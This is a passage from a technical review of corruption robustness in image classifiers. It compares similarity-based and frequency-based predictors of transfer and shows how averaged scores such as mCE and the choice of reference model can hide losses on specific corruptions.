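where A is a large random sample of alterations from the training scheme, and c ranges over random versions of the corruption. Mintun and colleagues used 100 pictures, 100 versions of each corruption and 100,000 training alterations.

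The minimal sample distance uses the training alteration closest to the test corruption because a few relevant examples can be enough to keep error low. Mintun and colleagues showed this by training networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and testing them on impulse noise. As the share of impulse noise in training fell, the distance between the average training alteration and the average test corruption grew steadily, but error stayed low until almost none of the training pictures had impulse noise. The minimal sample distance also stayed low over most of the range, so it followed the error much better than the distance between averages did.

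They then tested the measure on 512 training schemes, one for each possible subset of AugMix's nine basic edits. Five of these edits are geometric, such as rotation, and four change colours. For each scheme, they trained a CIFAR-10 network and compared its error on each corruption with the minimal sample distance. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities rank the schemes identically and around 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

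The correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 main corruptions, including impulse noise (0.90), motion blur (0.86), fog (0.68) and contrast (0.66). It was low for pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27). Mintun and colleagues suggest that it is low for brightness because brightness is a single property that varies greatly between pictures, so the features may represent it poorly. Features from a different network gave similar correlations.

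These correlations are strong, but the 512 schemes are not independent tests because they share the same nine edits. One edit, solarize, adds bright pixels to a picture, much as impulse noise does. Schemes with solarize were closer to impulse noise and had lower error on it. Sideways shifts did the same for motion blur, because overlaid shifted copies of a picture look like a blur. Much of a correlation may therefore come from whether a scheme contains one useful edit.

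Published training methods mostly followed the same trend. Patch Gaussian was close to the noise corruptions and to glass blur, whose shuffled pixels resemble noise. AutoAugment was an exception, because its distance from fog did not predict its error on fog.

A later experiment used a similar measure with features from another network. In *PRIME*, Modas, Rade and colleagues (2021) designed a training method that combines random filters, warps and colour changes. For each corrupted ImageNet picture, they searched 100 altered copies of the original for the one with the most similar features. The average distance to that copy was 0.0175 for AugMix and 0.0077 for PRIME. PRIME was also more accurate on corrupted pictures from 100 ImageNet classes, at 71.6% compared with 60.7% for AugMix. Comparing two methods supports the measure only weakly, because they differ in many other ways.

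PRIME's separate parts also show that training on an edit can improve accuracy on corruptions it resembles, even when its name doesn't suggest the resemblance. Training on the colour changes alone raised accuracy on the noise family from 27.3% to 67.4%, without adding any noise. Modas and colleagues found that mixing several colour changes can make a picture look grainy, as noise does. The same training barely changed accuracy on the weather family.

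### Testing on unfamiliar corruptions

If networks improve mainly on corruptions that resemble those they were trained on, they should improve less on a benchmark of unfamiliar corruptions. Mintun and colleagues built such a benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar, from 30 new corruptions. They generated many candidate sets, kept those about as hard as ImageNet-C for a network with standard training, and selected the ten corruptions that contributed most to the distance from ImageNet-C. They fixed this procedure before looking at how the training methods performed.

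The table gives average error in per cent, with corruptions applied in memory. The gain is the reduction in error compared with standard training.

| Training | ImageNet-C | Gain | ImageNet-C-bar | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | – | 57.7 | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 3.1 | 55.7 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 8.9 | 52.4 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 8.8 | 56.6 | 1.1 |
| Adversarial noise | 48.8 | 9.3 | 53.9 | 3.8 |

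Patch Gaussian's gain shrank the most, from 8.8 points to 1.1. AugMix had almost the same gain on ImageNet-C but kept more than half of it, probably because its wider range of edits is more likely to include something similar to a new corruption. Five networks whose robustness came mainly from other sources, such as more training data or a different design, showed no consistent decline on the new set, so the new corruptions are unlikely to be simply harder.

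Results on individual corruptions help to compare similarity with frequency. The next table again gives error in per cent.

| Training | Blue noise sample | Brown noise | Checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68.6 | 37.5 | 49.4 |
| AugMix | 43.2 | 38.8 | 46.1 |
| Patch Gaussian | 60.3 | 38.9 | 48.5 |
| Adversarial noise | 35.8 | 41.0 | 56.9 |

Brown noise is mostly low-frequency, so if the frequency explanation is right, training on noise should raise a network's error on it. Adversarial noise training did raise the error, from 37.5% to 41.0%, but Mintun and colleagues used a network that its developers had already trained with different settings, which could account for part of the rise. Patch Gaussian is a fairer comparison because its network was trained in the same way as the standard one. Its error rose by only 1.4 points on ImageNet and by 2.9 points in the CIFAR-10 version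 of the test. AugMix, which does not train on noise, also did slightly worse on brown noise, so noise training is not the only possible cause.

The blue noise sample corruption scatters dark pixels in a fine, evenly spaced pattern. It was far from the ImageNet-C corruptions in the feature space, yet every training method reduced the error on it. Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may have failed here, since the pattern is conceptually close to impulse noise. Blue noise is mostly high-frequency, so the frequency explanation correctly predicts the gain from noise training. Without blue noise sample and checkerboard, Patch Gaussian's average error would be 57.2%, almost the same as the 57.4% from standard training.

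Chromatic aberration, a CIFAR-10 corruption, gives the opposite result. It imitates a lens that focuses different colours at slightly different places, which leaves coloured fringes along edges. Training with Patch Gaussian raised the error on this corruption from 42.9% to 59.5%, although the frequency explanation would probably predict an improvement from noise training because the fringes are fairly fine detail. That prediction is uncertain because Mintun and colleagues did not measure the corruption's frequency content.

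### Comparing the two predictors

Frequency and similarity give the same predictions for many of the largest effects. Both predict that Gaussian-noise training will help with other noises and with glass blur, and both suggest that it will do little for fog. They differ when the training and test corruptions have little in common. The frequency explanation can predict a loss of accuracy, because a network that relies less on fine detail may rely more on something that the test corruption disturbs. A large minimal sample distance predicts only that the benefit will be small, so it cannot distinguish corruptions on which noise training leaves accuracy unchanged from those on which it makes accuracy much worse.

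Researchers have also tested the frequency and similarity accounts on different questions. Yin and colleagues asked which corruptions a given training scheme would improve performance on, while Mintun and colleagues asked which of 512 training schemes would do best on a given corruption. Predicting cross-corruption transfer requires ranking corruptions for a single network, and a high correlation across training schemes does not show that similarity can do this. Fog noise would be a useful test of both accounts, but Mintun and colleagues did not measure its distance from fog in the feature space. The similarity account would explain the failure of fog-noise training only if that distance were large.

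The predictors also need different information. A researcher can find a corruption's frequency content from pairs of original and corrupted pictures alone. Predicting its effect on a network also requires knowing which frequencies the training makes the network rely on, which usually means training and testing the network. The minimal sample distance requires a clean-trained network and many samples of the training alterations, but no network trained on those alterations, so researchers can use it to compare training schemes before running them. Both methods need examples of the test corruption, so neither can give a specific prediction for one that nobody has yet photographed or simulated. However, a researcher who expects smooth changes in lighting, for instance, can guess their frequencies in advance.

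## What an average corruption score hides

Papers on robustness usually summarise a classifier's results on all corruptions in one number, either the average accuracy or the mean corruption error (mCE). On CIFAR-10-C, adversarial training improves average accuracy but worsens mCE, so whether a training method appears to help can depend on which number is used.

### Two ways to average

Let E[k, s](f) be the error of classifier f on corruption k at severity s, with K corruptions and S severities. The average accuracy is

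1 − (1/KS) · Σ E[k, s](f)

where the sum runs over all corruptions and severities. For mCE, one first computes a corruption error for each corruption by dividing the classifier's error by that of a reference model r:

CE[k](f) = Σ E[k, s](f) / Σ E[k, s](r)

Both of these sums run over the severities. The mCE is the average of the K corruption errors, usually multiplied by 100.

Hendrycks and Dietterich chose AlexNet as the reference for ImageNet-C. They divide a classifier's errors by AlexNet's because some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for example, often hides the subject more than a change in brightness does. They add that any reference would do, even one that is always wrong, in which case mCE is the average error. Yin and colleagues use their clean-trained network instead. It scores 100 by definition, so a score above 100 means that the training made things worse. Scores with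 different references are not comparable, and the choice still varies. *uTHCD-C* (2026), a benchmark of handwritten Tamil characters, uses VGG16-BN.

The choice of reference model also affects how much each corruption counts, because an extra point of error raises mCE more on corruptions where the reference makes fewer errors. Yin and colleagues' clean-trained network had an error of 5.1% on brightness and 45.7% on impulse noise, so with it as the reference, a point on brightness counts nine times as much as a point on impulse noise. AlexNet's errors on these corruptions in ImageNet-C are 56.5% and 92.3%, so with AlexNet as the reference, a point on brightness counts only 1.6 times as much. An mCE based on AlexNet is therefore much closer to a plain average of errors.

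### The same results under different scores

Training with Gaussian noise raised the average accuracy of Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network across corruptions from 77.3% to 82.9%. Three other noises (shot, impulse and speckle) accounted for 88% of that gain. On the other corruptions, average accuracy rose only from 80.6% to 81.4%. The imbalance was even greater on ImageNet, where average accuracy rose from 50.9% to 57.4% over 12 corruptions but only from 53.5% to 53.7% over the nine that were not noises.

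The mCE on CIFAR-10-C barely improved, from 100 to 98. The table gives the errors behind some of the ratios, in per cent.

| Tested on | Clean-trained error | Noise-trained error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 32.3 | 7.7 | 0.24 |
| Impulse noise | 45.7 | 16.9 | 0.37 |
| Pixelation | 26.8 | 10.2 | 0.38 |
| Brightness | 5.1 | 7.6 | 1.49 |
| Contrast reduction | 17.8 | 43.0 | 2.42 |
| Fog | 10.0 | 28.1 | 2.80 |

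Noise training removed about 25 points of error on shot noise and added 18 on fog, but the fog result changes mCE more than twice as much. mCE averages the ratio of the network's error to a reference error on each corruption. This ratio can fall by at most 1, when the network makes no errors, but it can rise much further if the reference error is small. Without fog and contrast, the noise-trained network's mCE would be 73 instead of 98.

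The next table compares five networks from the same paper. The averages excluding noise corruptions, the relative mCE and the last two columns are calculated from the paper's published accuracies. The low-pass network has a filter in front that removes fine detail.

| Training | Average accuracy (%) | Without noises (%) | mCE | mCE without noises | Relative mCE | Corruptions made worse | Largest loss (points) |
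|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 77.3 | 80.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | – | – |
| Gaussian noise | 82.9 | 81.4 | 98 | 115 | 85 | 6 of 15 | 25.2 (contrast) |
| Adversarial | 80.9 | 81.7 | 108 | 120 | 44 | 7 of 15 | 17.3 (fog) |
| Low-pass filter | 83.0 | 86.3 | 89 | 91 | 64 | 3 of 15 | 13.1 (contrast) |
| AutoAugment | 86.1 | 87.2 | 64 | 66 | 58 | 1 of 15 | 2.5 (pixelation) |

The noise-trained and low-pass networks are practically tied on average accuracy, but outside the noise family the low-pass network is almost 5 points better. Outside that family, noise training slightly improves average accuracy but clearly worsens mCE. Average accuracy counts a point on fog the same as a point on glass blur, so it favours methods that help with the corruptions on which networks do worst. To get a good mCE against a clean-trained reference, a network must keep its accuracy where the reference already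 did well.

Adversarial training raised the network's average accuracy by 3.7 points but lowered its accuracy on brightness from 94.9% to 87.1%. Its error on brightness was 2.6 times the reference error, almost as high a ratio as on fog. A user might consider 87% on brightness perfectly good, but in this mCE it counts as one of the network's worst results.

Relative mCE, which Hendrycks and Dietterich also propose, gives a third ranking. It measures how much a classifier's error rises above its error on clean pictures:

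Σ (E[k, s](f) − E[clean](f)) / Σ (E[k, s](r) − E[clean](r))

Relative mCE is meant to credit classifiers that lose little accuracy when images are corrupted. The adversarially trained network has the best relative mCE in the table, at 44, mainly because it starts from a lower clean accuracy of 87.3%. Brightness changes lower its accuracy by only 0.2 points, compared with 1.3 for the clean-trained network, but it still labels far fewer of the altered pictures correctly. A relative score therefore means little unless the clean accuracy is reported with it.

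The choice of reference network can change which of two networks scores better. With the clean-trained network as the reference, the adversarially trained one has an mCE of 108. With the reference swapped, the clean-trained one has an mCE of 120, so each network looks worse than the other. This is because doubling the reference's error on a corruption adds 100 points to the score for that corruption, while halving it subtracts only 50. A geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the ratios, would avoid the contradiction, giving 76 for noise training and 93 for adversarial training, with the clean-trained network at 100. But it would hide the losses on fog and contrast even more than mCE does.

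### How the choice of corruptions sets the weights

Both averages weight every corruption equally, so a benchmark with several similar corruptions gives extra weight to whatever they have in common. Laugros and colleagues tested ImageNet-C for this problem by splitting it into the eight corruptions with the most overlap (the three noises, the four blurs and pixelation) and the seven others, which are mostly changes in weather and lighting.

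They then compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with four versions that other researchers had made more robust. The table gives the mean corruption error on each set, relative to AlexNet, with the improvement over the ordinary network in brackets.

| ResNet-50 training | Eight overlapping corruptions | Seven others |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81 | 73 |
| Pictures repainted in artistic styles | 71 (10) | 68 (5) |
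| AugMix | 66 (15) | 65 (8) |
| Learned noise | 60 (21) | 68 (5) |
| DeepAugment | 59 (22) | 63 (10) |

All four networks improved about twice as much or more on the first set. Laugros and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's imbalance. They argue that researchers who judge their methods on ImageNet-C will tend to favour those that help with noise and blur. That is plausible, but the test doesn't isolate overlap as the cause. The ordinary network had more room to improve on the first set, and the network trained on learned noise had a direct advantage on the three noises.

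Whether AugMix or learned noise ranks higher depends on how the two sets of corruptions are weighted. AugMix is 6 points worse than learned noise on the first set and 3 points better on the second, so learned noise has the better average if the first set has more than a third of the total weight. In ImageNet-C the first set has eight-fifteenths, so learned noise ranks higher there. AugMix would be the better choice for a user who cared mainly about weather and lighting.

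Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as the expected accuracy when corruptions occur as often as they do in the real world, so more common corruptions count more. Equal weights stand in for these frequencies, which nobody has measured and which would vary from one use to another.

Yin and colleagues' results can illustrate how the frequency of each corruption affects the average score. The mixes of pictures below are invented, and the accuracies are in per cent.

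| Mix of pictures | Clean-trained | Gaussian noise | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dim indoor photographs: 40% shot noise, 20% motion blur, 20% JPEG compression, 20% clean | 78.5 | 89.3 | 84.0 |
| Roadside camera: 20% fog, 20% low contrast, 20% motion blur, 40% clean | 89.1 | 78.7 | 93.7 |

The noise-trained network is the best of the three indoors and the worst by the road, though nothing about the network has changed.

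Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, tried to match the test corruptions to the intended use. They gave the language model GPT-4o a description of each of six settings, such as driving, medical imaging and satellite photography, and asked it to choose suitable corruptions from a fixed list. They repeated this ten times per setting and kept the majority choices. GPT-4o chose brightness, contrast and rotation in every setting, and added simulated clouds for satellite pictures. CLIP was the most robust of the three models overall, but SigLIP did relatively better in some settings. The method does not estimate how common each corruption is, so the chosen corruptions still have equal weights in the mCE. Setting realistic weights would require a sample of pictures from the intended use.

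### What to report alongside the average

A full table of accuracy by corruption and severity would let readers apply their own weights. It would also show losses that an average over severities hides. For example, the accuracy lost on contrast after training on noise is small at the mildest severity and very large at the strongest.

Few readers will study 75 numbers for every network, so it also helps to report the number of corruptions on which training lowered accuracy, and the largest drop. In Yin and colleagues' results, these two figures separate AutoAugment from Gaussian noise more clearly than the average accuracies do. A drop of half a point may only reflect variation between training runs, so the count should exclude changes of that size or be based on several runs.

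Measuring transfer requires a score that excludes the corruption family used in training. Rusak and colleagues set a good example by reporting accuracy both on all of ImageNet-C and without the noise corruptions, and by putting a score in brackets when the training included a test corruption. On the full benchmark, their Gaussian-noise network beat AugMix by 49.4% to 48.3%, but AugMix was ahead when the noises were excluded. A reader who saw only the overall scores would be wrong about which method helps more with unfamiliar corruptions.

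Deciding whether a score belongs in brackets sometimes takes judgment. Rusak and colleagues left the brackets off for the network trained on learned noise with patterns three pixels wide, arguing that this noise was different enough from the test noises. That network scored 50.4% on the whole benchmark and 47.0% without the noises, much the same pattern as for Gaussian noise. Leaving out the whole noise family avoids judging how different two noises are.

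Papers should also state whether they used the saved JPEG files or corruptions applied in memory, since the saved files can hide most of the loss on fog and contrast. Rusak and colleagues say which they used in a footnote.

The case for a single score is still strong. Hendrycks and Dietterich created a fixed benchmark partly to prevent "moving goal posts and result cherry picking". With 15 corruptions and five severities, almost any method will improve something, so a researcher free to choose which results to emphasise can make a poor method look good. A score fixed in advance removes that freedom. It also lets readers compare dozens of networks quickly, and researchers need a single number when they choose settings such as the strength of training noise.

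With custom weights, researchers would regain some of the freedom that a fixed score removes, unless they chose the weights before seeing the results. It works best to report the standard score with the full table, because the score keeps comparisons consistent and the table shows which corruptions a gain came from.

### Reporting in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still rely heavily on averages. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) evaluates adversarially trained networks on all 19 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C. It reports average accuracy, overall and at each severity, and finds that its method beats the next best by 0.57%. A gain of about 11 points on one corruption, with no change on the other 18, would produce that result. The averages by severity do not show whether this happened, because each one combines all the corruptions.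 For adversarial training in particular, readers would want separate results for fog and contrast.

*Suppress and Diversify* also averages over benchmarks. It proposes a way to favour stable features in a network's first layers early in training, and its main table gives mCE on four benchmarks and the mean of the four. Two of the benchmarks, ImageNet-C and one built from a newer set of test photographs, use the same 15 corruptions, so those corruptions have half the weight in the final score. The third is ImageNet-C-bar, and the fourth is ImageNet-3DCC, whose corruptions take scene depth into account.

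The average corruption score can improve even when the score on one benchmark gets worse. Adding the method to AugMix lowered the average mCE from 74.4 to 71.9 and the ImageNet-C score from 72.8 to 68.1. But the score on ImageNet-C-bar, whose corruptions were chosen to be unlike those of ImageNet-C, rose slightly, from 74.8 to 75.4.

*Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same four benchmarks and the same average. One of its methods stops updating a network's early layers partway through training. Adding this method to AutoAugment improved the average from 74.9 to 74.1 and the ImageNet-C score from 73.2 to 70.6, but worsened the ImageNet-C-bar score from 76.9 to 78.6. The two papers share several authors, so they are weak evidence about the field's habits.

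The baseline AugMix network, without any additions, has an mCE of 72.8 on ImageNet-C in one paper and 71.7 in another. That difference of 1.1 is larger than the improvement of 0.9 that Yang and colleagues got from adding their early-layer method to AugMix.

A breakdown by condition can be informative even when the average barely changes. *Suppress and Diversify* also tested networks that label every part of a street scene, using real photographs taken in fog, at night, in rain and in snow. The average score for one network, CCNet, changed only from 41.5 to 41.2, but its score at night rose from 8.7 to 13.9 and its score in rain fell from 49.9 to 44.5. The drop in rain would matter to someone choosing a network for a rainy city.

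Leaderboards have the same limitation when they rank networks by one average. Siedel and colleagues compare their method with those on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, using average accuracy on the 15 main corruptions. In late 2025, RobustBench's top method for corrupted CIFAR pictures was NoisyMix, which combines AugMix with noise and blends of different training pictures. Siedel and colleagues also use noise in some of their networks, but they leave out the types that appear in the test. They report a second average over unfamiliar corruptions from the CIFAR version of ImageNet-C-bar.

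The second average helps check whether gains carry over to unfamiliar corruptions. On CIFAR-10, adding noise and randomly erasing parts of the pictures raised accuracy from 71.6% to 85.0% on the main corruptions and from 70.5% to 81.4% on the unfamiliar ones, so most of the gain carried over. On Tiny ImageNet, the same additions raised the two averages by only about 3 and 2 points. Very small differences in the rankings are less reliable, because Siedel and colleagues report the best of three runs. In their main comparison on CIFAR-10, their best network beat NoisyMix by 92.41% to 92.35%, which could easily be chance.

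Some recent benchmarks report more than an average. *uTHCD-C* reports the mean and spread over five rounds of training and testing, and lists clean accuracy separately. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tests models that answer questions about pictures, using 133 combinations of corruption and severity. It reports the largest drop in accuracy and the share of severe failures, defined as drops of more than a tenth of clean accuracy.

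Saxena and colleagues' results show why the extra measures are useful. On one set of questions, corruptions removed an average of 4.4% of the benefit that Molmo2-8B got from seeing the picture, and 7.7% of the benefit for InternVL3.5-4B. Molmo2-8B was more robust on average and had fewer severe failures (4.5% of tests against 9.8%), but its largest drop was bigger (33.9 points against 30.5). The mildest glass blur lowered average accuracy by 8.1 points, while the strongest darkening lowered it by only 1.6. Averaging over severities does not require severity levels to be comparable between corruptions, but a reader who looks only at "mild" corruptions could easily assume they are all harmless.

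### Models trained on web-scale data

A high average on ImageNet-C is weaker evidence of robustness for models trained on web-scale data, which may already include similar corruptions. Li and colleagues built the LAION-C benchmark for such models. Its six artificial distortions rebuild the picture from small tiles of other pictures (mosaic), shift strips of it sideways (glitched), redraw it with short vertical lines, change the brightness of alternate squares, cover it with geometric shapes, or cover it with patches of other pictures (stickers).

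To check that these distortions are less familiar, Li and colleagues measured the distance between features of the benchmark images and features of images from the web collection LAION. The distance was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. LAION-C also separated the models better. Across nine models trained on web data, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 27 points on LAION-C and about 10 on other common robustness tests.

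The new benchmark ranks some models differently from ImageNet-C. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, Kendall's rank correlation between the two benchmarks, which compares the order of every pair of models, was 0.66. Ignoring ties, the benchmarks order roughly one pair in six differently. ImageNet-C is still informative about these models, but it is a poor guide to choosing between two with similar scores.

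LAION-C does not solve the problem of averaging. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two vision transformers and the average human observer.

| Distortion | BEiT-v2-L | ViT-B (AugReg) | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 52.4 | 46.4 | 50.8 |
| Vertical lines | 44.8 | 42.8 | 43.6 |
| Glitched | 63.2 | 62.0 | 71.0 |
| Brightness checkerboard | 70.2 | 71.4 | 53.1 |
| Geometric shapes | 11.8 | 42.4 | 34.3 |
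| Stickers | 43.8 | 17.6 | 29.1 |
| Average | 47.7 | 47.1 | 47.0 |

The three averages are within a point of each other, but BEiT-v2-L did worst on geometric shapes and best on stickers, while ViT-B did the opposite, even though both distortions cover parts of the picture. If the benchmark had included only one of these distortions, one model would have scored clearly higher than the others.

LAION-C also does not test whether web-scale models have the weaknesses that noise training causes in smaller ones, because it includes neither fog nor an overall loss of contrast. Its brightness checkerboard adds sharp edges, which those two corruptions do not. Testing for the trade-off would require fine-tuning copies of a web-scale model with and without noise, then comparing them on fog and contrast corruptions applied in memory. The comparison would be informative even if the original training data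 included foggy pictures, because both copies would have started with the same exposure to them.
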